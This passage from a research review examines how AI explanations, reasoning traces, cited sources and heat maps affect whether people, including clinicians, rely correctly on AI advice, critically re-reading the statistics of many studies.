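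*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses a different test, which estimates when a model has settled on an answer from its internal state. Across nine openly available models and seven sets of problems, the written reasoning often continued after that point. Those later steps cannot have produced the answer, and a reader has no way to tell them from the earlier ones. However, the models were fairly small, and the method estimates when an answer formed, not what produced it.

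*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that found traces tend to be faithful to the model's actual reasoning when the model needs the written steps to solve the problem. A trace for a long calculation may therefore deserve more trust than one for a question the model could answer without writing out steps.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that even a faithful trace can contain a mistake. Readers may also fail to notice when an explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw responses one at a time trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones.

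### Length, sources and contradictions

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports that longer explanations make people more confident. In the study, 301 participants each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some questions were trivia. Others came from exams up to professional level, and few participants knew enough to answer those themselves.

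The researchers measured discrimination as the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the models contained useful information that the explanations did not convey.

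In a second set of experiments, the explanations began by saying that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. They then gave long reasons (typically 64 to 115 words), short reasons or none. People were most confident when given long reasons and least confident when given none. Discrimination was 0.54 with long reasons and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference.

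Participants responded to the opening phrases, which the researchers had attached without regard to how likely each answer was to be right. When the researchers later kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's internal probability, both calibration and discrimination improved. This result comes from selecting data afterwards, and it did not make participants' own answers to the examination questions more accurate. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are long out of date.

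Kim and colleagues had 308 participants each answer eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. The chatbot's answer came with an explanation, with clickable sources that participants could check, with both, or with neither. The last column of the table averages the results for right and wrong answers.

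| Shown with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which is probably why participants with no help found the wrong answers more convincing than the right ones. Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the paper reports no reliable difference between the two. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of that reduction.

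Most people (189 of 308) never opened a source. People rejected 37% of wrong answers when they opened a source, 24% when they left the sources unopened, and about 20% when there were no sources. Careful people may have opened sources more often and might have rejected more wrong answers anyway. The sources were also mostly accurate and relevant, unlike many chatbot citations.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes, then gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so in this set a contradiction always meant the answer was wrong. People still followed the answers with contradictory explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions,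 so differences between the questions may account for part of the drop.

### Explanations for false claims

A language model can also defend a false claim because someone asked it to. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write such explanations for news headlines and trivia. They asked 1,192 people to rate 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict, which was false about half the time, and could revise their rating. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the verdict alone or with an explanation.

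| Effect on belief in headlines (points on the five-point scale) | False verdict alone | Added by a deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The verdict caused most of the damage, and adding the explanation increased the damage by a little over 40%. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no less affected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation.

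Explanations that would not have supported the verdict even if they had been true were 0.35 points less persuasive about false headlines. People can notice that a reason does not support a conclusion without knowing the facts. The researchers found no such effect for true headlines.

The claim in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones, has weaker support. The researchers measured persuasion by how far a person's rating moved. Someone who starts out roughly right can move much further away from the truth than towards it, so an equally convincing honest explanation would seem less persuasive. The researchers also did not preregister this comparison, and they mislabelled at least one item. The paper's example from the trivia set treats the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange as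 deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The results for headlines do not depend on that item.

### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

The entrance-examination experiment by Palod and colleagues also tested the other kinds of text that users of reasoning models are likely to see. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. One group of 25 saw only the answers. A second group also saw the model's reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of it. A fourth saw an argument for the answer that another model had written afterwards, and a fifth saw arguments for and against the answer. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

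| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

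False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Some of the acceptance rates differ by about a point between the paper's tables.

According to the abstract, traces and one-sided arguments are dangerous because they "increase user acceptance of LLM predictions regardless of their correctness", and only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper also says that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone.

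The results in the table do not support this. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The gap between the two rates, which measures discrimination, was 21.0 points with traces and 20.8 with arguments on both sides, compared with 6.2 for the answer alone. Two-sided arguments led to the same accuracy as traces by somewhat raising acceptance of right answers and somewhat lowering acceptance of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points.

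Most of these differences could be due to chance. The paper reports no significance tests, and each group made at most 200 judgements. In a rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent, only two differences from the answer-only group are significant at the usual 5% level: the higher acceptance of right answers with traces (p ≈ .03) and with one-sided arguments (p ≈ .04). Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. The seven-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers, which is the main evidence for showing both sides, has a standard error of about seven points. The differences in accuracy and false trust are also within sampling error. The experiment therefore does not establish that traces are dangerous or that arguments on both sides are a remedy.

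Participants were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written the argument afterwards. They said the same of the actual trace in only 57% of cases. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not. They judged 56% of answers correctly when they found it helpful and 67% when they did not, though this difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

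The paper's example of a two-sided explanation suggests a difficulty with the format. The explanation concerns a correct answer to a calculus problem. The argument against the answer lists slips someone might have made, such as a wrong sign or a forgotten factor of one half, but doesn't find any. A reader who knows some calculus may find that reassuring, but a reader who doesn't may take it as a reason to reject a correct answer.

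### Picture puzzles and law-school questions

The same team can get opposite results on different tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) first used visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. In one study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then an explanation, either written or shown as a heat map over the picture. They could change their answers at each step.

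| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made participants more accurate but did not raise their confidence. The explanation made them more confident without improving their accuracy. It did not help them catch the AI's errors either. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation.

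In a second study of the puzzles, with 100 students, those who read written explanations corrected 16% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group with AI help. The differences between groups were not quite statistically significant (p = .055).

The team then gave 80 students ten logical reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test, again with an AI that was right on six. A wrong answer from the AI counted as corrected only if the student rejected it and chose the right one.

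| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Model-written explanations raised accuracy by 24 points, far more than the average gain in any of the meta-analyses. Students who read them were the only group to do better than the AI alone. They followed correct advice more often and incorrect advice less often, which a general rise in compliance cannot produce.

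The study is small, however, with only 20 students in each group. Students corrected errors in 38 of 80 cases with model-written explanations and in 22 of 80 without any. A difference that large would be unusual by chance, but all the cases come from the same four questions. The paper also prints identical test statistics for corrected errors and for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

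The contrast between the tasks has several possible causes. ChatGPT-5 wrote the law-school explanations, while an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote those for the puzzles. Claude had trouble counting the shapes, so the researchers had to supply the counts for some puzzles. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the task, the model and the quality of the explanations all changed together. Better explanations alone might have produced the difference.

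### Explanations beside the evidence

Explanations may matter less when people can easily see the evidence behind an answer. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI that fact-checked claims, such as that a windmill never produces as much energy as it took to build. For each of eight claims, they chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict in the same window. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and the third saw no reasons, only the verdict and a certainty score.

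| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

Explanations did not reliably change which verdicts people used, but they reduced how much people read. This did no visible harm here, but the explanations quoted the documents and the researchers had edited them for quality. Explanations from a careless system might do more harm if people relied on them instead of reading the documents. All three groups distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones well, using the right ones 37 to 39 points more often. But choosing to "do more research" is easier than finding the right answer, so these gaps are not comparable with those in other experiments.

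Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence can prevent the over-reliance that explanations cause elsewhere. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it because every group had the evidence. The most useful comparison is with Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people opened a source only about a quarter of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that their participants read more because the documents were inside the task, not behind a link to another site. The cost-benefit account also predicts this.

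The correlation of .425 between reported trust and reliance, cited in the section on measurement, comes from the same study. The paper also reports negative correlations within each of the three groups (−.17 to −.35). Because the groups did not differ detectably in trust, these are hard to reconcile with a positive correlation overall, so the .425 figure is less certain than it appears.

An explanation can also point to evidence that users already have. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) watched 23 experienced quiz players compete in teams with AI partners. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, then saw two AI systems' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final one. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, which was better than either the players or the AI systems did alone.

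Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. The explanations were not assigned at random, so the systems that cited clues may simply have been better. Explanations also had little influence overall. Observers coded teams' stated reasons for revising their answers, and explanations accounted for 4.4% of the decisions, compared with 54.8% for agreement between AI systems.

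Gor and colleagues also compared the features of an explanation that predicted a right answer with those that predicted the players' choice. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs that the AI was right. Players instead favoured explanations that contained quotations or were worded like the question. Grounding in specific evidence was the only feature near the top of both lists. But players improved at choosing between AI systems that disagreed, from 27% correct to 75% over the tournament. They were playing a scored game and could learn from the results, which fits the argument of Berger and colleagues about feedback.

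### Whether the ability to check explains the results

The verification account fits several of these experiments. A law-school question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Laypeople cannot check an explanation this way when the task is a professional examination question or an unfamiliar headline, and in those experiments the explanations mainly made people more confident or more easily misled.

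The picture puzzles fit less well, because the whole puzzle is also in front of the user. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people struggle to turn sentences back into shapes. If so, how hard it is to check matters more than whether checking is possible. That is reasonable, but researchers who measure effort only after seeing the results can explain away any failure.

The expert-written explanations are a bigger problem for the account. They accompanied the same kind of question, and students could in principle check them just as well, but accuracy was 17 points lower than with the model's explanations. Students also rated the experts' explanations as less clear. Being able to check an explanation may be necessary, but the wording evidently affects whether people do so.

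Kim and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether explanations work by giving people something to check, because they varied both the explanation and the availability of sources. If explanations work this way, they should help more when sources are available. Adding an explanation changed the gap between how often people followed right and wrong answers (right minus wrong) from −11.0 to −4.6 points without sources, and from 5.2 to 3.0 points with them. The predicted benefit did not appear, although the researchers found no reliable interaction in either direction. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but explanations did not help them use the sources better. People may have opened sources slightly less often when they had an explanation (p = .086).

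Palod and colleagues' data offer another comparison, because participants said before each problem whether they could solve it.

| Correct judgements | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 64.0% | 56.7% |

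Three of the four kinds of explanation helped more when people thought they could solve the problem with time, which would make sense if they were checking the steps. Summaries helped more when people thought they could not solve the problem even with time. A summary leaves out most of the steps, so it may give a capable reader too little to check, but that would not explain why it seemed to help people who thought they could not solve the problem. Each group had 25 people and was divided further by how they rated each problem, so either pattern could be chance.

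## Studies of professionals and of systems in use

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or people recruited online, and many of them judged things they knew little about. Doctors have years of training and are responsible for their patients, so they might read explanations more critically. Researchers have tested this with hundreds of clinicians, but usually on written cases or stored images, where their decisions did not affect patients. Studies of people using a system in their daily work are much rarer.

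### Fuller and thinner explanations

Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, asked seven primary care clinicians to diagnose fictional patients with balance disorders, in which none of them had specialised. The clinicians entered each patient's details into what looked like a working program, which returned a diagnosis. The researchers had written all eight diagnoses beforehand and made four of them wrong. Four clinicians saw a comprehensive explanation, which listed every relevant fact from the patient's history, symptoms and examinations. The other three saw a selective one, which listed only examination results.

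| Explanation | Right diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 12 of 13 (92%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Selective | 9 of 12 (75%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |

Bussone and colleagues conclude that fuller explanations led clinicians to rely too much on the system, and that less detailed ones led them to rely too much on themselves. The counts also fit a simpler description, in which clinicians given comprehensive explanations accepted more diagnoses, both correct and incorrect, and the two groups were right about equally often. Even this is uncertain with only seven participants, because three of them (two in the comprehensive group) accepted every diagnosis they saw.

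The clinicians' comments are more informative than the counts. One who saw comprehensive explanations deferred to the system, saying "The system knows more than me", and another thought the program reasoned as doctors do. Those who saw only examination results assumed that the program had ignored the patient's history, which they considered essential, and trusted it less. Both groups used the length of a list to judge the quality of a reasoning process that did not exist.

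More detailed explanations do not always increase trust. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In one of these, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions, from a confidence score to a map of the tumour and then a more elaborate map. As the detail increased, clinicians understood the output less and diagnosed less accurately, while their trust stayed the same. *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2023) compared four classes of explanation in clinical decision support. It found that explanations could lead to over-reliance, even though users considered two of the classes easier to understand.

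### A model that looks at the wrong thing

In a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians use explanations to catch errors, as the error-detection account predicts. According to Michigan Engineering, the participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 participants saw explanations beside the AI's predictions and 231 saw only the predictions.

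Some of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced each prediction. For the biased models, the explanations pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

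Biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, so the explanations recovered about two points at most. With the accurate model and explanations, clinicians did over four points better than with no AI, but some or all of that gain may have come from the predictions alone.

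This is the strongest clinical evidence against relying on explanations to expose a faulty model. The sample was large, the researchers assigned explanations at random, and a clinician could recognise the flaw. Some participants may not have looked closely. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. Others may have seen the highlighted bone and taken it for imprecise highlighting, because a heat map shows which areas influenced a model's output but not what the model detected there.

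### What an explanation adds to good advice

When an AI's advice is usually right, clinicians gain a lot from the advice and little from the explanation. In a study by Jin and colleagues, which Ud Din and colleagues rate among the most reliable, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the heat maps prompted were wrong.

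*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with a different kind of explanation. Nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with explanations too. The explanations compared parts of the image with images from the model's training, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like a 30-week one they have seen before.

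| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| Clinicians with the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| Clinicians with the estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

Explanations did not make a significant difference, but Nicolson and colleagues tested for one as if different people had taken part in each stage, which can make a small improvement harder to detect. Explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident in their own estimates but did not raise their trust in the model.

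Individual results varied widely around the averages. One clinician agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and attitudes to AI did not predict who would benefit. However, clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved (r = −.74 between perceived helpfulness and change in error). In other studies, people have been poor judges of whether an explanation helped. This study had only ten participants, so the correlation could easily be much weaker in a larger group.

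*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone (p = .013). Even so, only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

Clinicians themselves want explanations. In a survey of 33 physicians by Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, 88% agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis, yet half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. The review by Ud Din and colleagues shows a similar contrast between what clinicians say about explanations and how safely they use them:

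| What the studies measured | Studies that measured it directly | Found a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, mostly as rated by clinicians | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnosis and other decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The figure for decisions is probably too high. The reviewers count the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect, although the prediction alone accounted for nearly all of it. The median study had only ten clinicians. The two studies with positive results for safety used designs that made clinicians compare alternatives, for example by presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis, but they had 10 and 16 participants. An experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions about mammograms found that heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions.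 The reviewers left it out of their main tally because its authors drew the explanations by hand.

### Citations as reasons

Language models can cite guidelines, textbooks or case reports to support a diagnosis. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries used one such system, CORA. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

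The physicians' use of the advice depended heavily on what they thought of the sources:

| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician at first wrong: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician at first right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues call the lower left figure a safety risk, because physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to back a wrong one. But a supportive source was also evidence that CORA was right. CORA answered correctly on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supportive source, and on 65.8% of the others. The paper's figures imply that supportive sources accompanied about 85% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of nearly 2.

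In the 144 cases in the left column, CORA was right 121 times and the physicians' final answers were right 101 times. In the 75 cases in the right column, CORA was right 50 times and the physicians 40. In both columns, the physicians would have done better to accept CORA's answer every time. Overall, CORA alone would have been right on 87.5% of the decisions, about five percentage points more than the physicians who used it. By this measure they relied on it too little, although some of them accepted its wrong answers. A hospital might still prefer the physicians' decisions if the errors they catch are the most dangerous ones, but examination questions cannot show whether this is the case.

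The study also cannot show that the sources caused the physicians to change their answers. All the physicians saw sources, and those who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to judge its sources supportive. A comparison group that saw CORA's answers without sources would have helped separate these possibilities.

### Whether expertise protects

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) compared 623 members of the public with 153 primary care physicians. When the AI was right, explanations written by a language model gave laypeople the largest improvement in accuracy, about 13%, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Persuasive explanations also made laypeople more willing to trust the AI when it was wrong. Clinical training greatly weakened this effect but did not remove it. Xu says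 in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that an explanation that helps an expert can mislead a beginner.

The effect of clinicians' expertise is less consistent. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. The 2024 melanoma study found no relation between experience and improvement (correlation −.08). Specialists gained most in one of the small studies with a positive safety result, which showed clinicians similar past cases.

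These results need not conflict, because expertise has two opposing effects. Specialists are better able to notice that an explanation is wrong, but they have less need of a good one. Which effect is larger depends on how hard the cases are. Job titles are also a poor guide to expertise at a particular task. Primary care physicians are not dermatologists, and the sonographers, who usually estimate a fetus's age by measuring it, had no training in judging age by eye.

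Some studies include both professionals and laypeople but cannot be used to compare them. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 dermatology specialists diagnosed skin lesions and 104 laypeople played blackjack. Explanations in terms of familiar features brought people's choices closer to the model's without significantly improving accuracy. But the two groups did different tasks, and all the specialists saw explanations.

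### Stock allocation in a fashion company

Explanations led employees at a large multinational fashion company to reject good advice. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with employees who decided how many of each product to send to each store. They received recommendations from either an algorithm they could understand or an opaque one that performed about equally well. When they felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more of the opaque algorithm's recommendations and made better decisions with it.

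To find out why, the researchers conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made the allocation decisions. They attribute the result partly to "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject a recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand the process behind it. Suppose an algorithm recommends sending 12 coats to a store and shows that it based this on recent sales. An employee who thinks the weather will soon turn cold may raise the number to 20. If the opaque algorithm recommended 12, the employee would see no reasoning to correct. If the employee's corrections are usually worse than the original figure, the explanation lowers performance by prompting them.

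The interviews suggested another cause. Employees were more willing to accept opaque recommendations when peers they respected had helped to develop and test the algorithm, which DeStefano and colleagues call "social proofing". Part of the opaque algorithm's advantage may therefore have come from the peers' endorsement, not from the lack of anything to criticise. Neither the interviews nor the experiment can show how much each cause contributed.

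The finding seems to contradict the experiment by Von Zahn and colleagues, in which seeing how a program made predictions improved delegation. The difference may be that the allocation staff had a particular figure to dispute, while the participants in that experiment delegated before they saw a prediction.

The clinicians in Bussone's study compared the explanation with their own way of working. They deferred to the system when the two seemed to match and lost trust in it when they did not. Some of Nicolson's sonographers said the explanations confused them or made them lose interest in the model's estimate. People may be using the explanation to judge whether the system's reasoning matches their own, which is a poor test of whether the system is right.

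### Systems in clinical use

Only four of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed took place during real or nearly real patient care. Published field evidence is scarce, although the review covers only medical imaging and does not show how many such studies exist in other fields.

In one of the four, Carlile and colleagues introduced an AI into an emergency department in 2020 to help identify COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays. During their normal work, 45 physicians saw its prediction and a heat map. By the reviewers' account, the model was highly accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. They may have already reached the right diagnosis from other tests or been too busy to consult the display. Since everyone saw the heat map with the prediction, the study does not isolate the heat map's effect.

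Two studies from 2025 had better results. Liu and colleagues found that a system with real-time explanations improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries at three medical centres. Bashir and colleagues tested explanations of fetal ultrasound scans with 46 clinicians at six hospitals. The clinicians judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75% of cases. That figure measures the clinicians' opinion, not whether they could tell right outputs from wrong ones.

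A study described as "real-world" may not measure the effect of explanations in use. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports a "real-world user study" with kidney specialists and obstetricians, who valued the system's explanations more than its predictions. Among the eight participants whose accuracy the researchers could assess, accuracy was ten points higher with the system than without it, but the difference was far from significant (p = .619). Because the study compared the system with no AI, even a larger sample could not have isolated the effect of the explanations.

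### Realism and control

Each method gives up something that another provides:

| Method | Realism | Control | What it can show about cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with written cases or stored images | Low: no patient is affected | High: researchers choose the errors and who sees explanations | Whether the explanation changed people's answers |
| Field experiment | High: decisions have consequences | Moderate: staff talk to one another and know the system's history | Whether the version of the system changed decisions, but less clearly why |
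| Observation of a system in use | High | Low: everyone usually sees the same display | What people did, but not what they would have done without the explanation |
| Interviews | Depends on how well people remember and understand their own decisions | Low | Possible reasons, for an experiment to test |

Researchers can make written cases look realistic. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, intensive-care doctors chose doses using tables and graphs that resembled British hospital records. But *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* points out that simulated cases leave out things a clinician would notice in person, such as distress or changes in the skin. These omissions matter for reliance because a doctor could use the missing information to overrule the system.

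Trials with written cases also contain far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. Half of the diagnoses in Bussone's study were wrong. Researchers need errors to measure over-reliance, but even a large number of errors may yield few useful cases. Of the 736 decisions in the CORA study, only 48 were cases where the physician began with the right answer and the system was wrong. If a deployed system is right 95% of the time and its users would answer correctly on their own in 70% of the cases it gets wrong, 1,000 cases would include only 35 in which it could lead a user to abandon a right answer. A field study therefore has to be large or run for a long time.

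### Use over months

None of the 51 imaging studies followed clinicians over time, so none could show whether their reliance became better calibrated with practice, whether they stopped reading explanations, or whether they lost diagnostic skill. The clinicians in Nicolson's study were less willing to use machine learning in their own practice after the study than before (3.5 against 4.3 on a five-point scale), but nobody knows whether that would last once the tool became familiar.

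The laboratory results suggest reliance could change in either direction. Clinicians might stop reading explanations that appear thousands of times, as Srinivasan and Thomason's results hint, or learn from feedback which ones to doubt, as Berger and colleagues suggest. Whether they can learn this would depend on the feedback their job provides. A radiologist may later see the biopsy result, but an emergency physician who hands the patient to another department may never find out whether the diagnosis was right.

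## Whether designers check how their explanations are read

Designers could find many of the problems described so far by testing their explanations on readers before release. Companies need not publish such tests, so it is hard to measure how many designers run them. Researchers have instead counted the published papers on explainability that include a test with people.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

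In an early count, Adadi and Berrada (2018) arrived at 5% of papers, but they may not have been counting tests with people. Nourani and colleagues cite the figure as the share of papers that focused on evaluation with users. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, describe it as the share that evaluated a method and quantified its relevance, which a researcher could do without human readers.

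Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, and examined the 312 that introduced a method for explaining a model. Of these papers, 33% offered only examples that looked convincing, and 22% reported a study with users. The participants were experts in the relevant field in 23% of those user studies, or about 5% of all 312 papers. Automated tests became slightly more common over the period, but the share of papers with a user study stayed at around 20%.

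Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers that mentioned explainable AI or a similar term in the title or abstract. Only 253 of them also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They reviewed those by hand, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation on people.

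The true share is almost certainly higher. The search terms included "user test" and "user feedback" but not "user study", and the search covered only titles and abstracts. For example, *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) reports testing explanations on 179 people, but its abstract contains none of the required phrases, so the search would have missed it. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to only 7%. But Nauta and colleagues, who read the main text of each paper, found a share about 30 times as high as Suh and colleagues did, though in a smaller and more selective set of papers.

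| Audit | Papers examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adadi and Berrada | Papers on explainability up to 2018 | Evaluating a method; accounts differ on whether this meant with users | 5% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 conference papers that introduced a method | Any user study | 22% |
| Nauta and colleagues | The same 312 | A user study with experts in the field | 5% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers that mentioned explainability | A human test that the title or abstract also mentioned | 0.7% |
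| Suh and colleagues | The 237 relevant papers that mentioned human testing | An actual human test | 54% |

These percentages measure different things, so the drop from 22% to 0.7% does not mean that testing has declined. The last row may be the most surprising, because nearly half of the papers that used the vocabulary of human testing had not tested their explanations on anyone. Some claimed that their design was inherently explainable, and others compared the explanations with labels people had written earlier.

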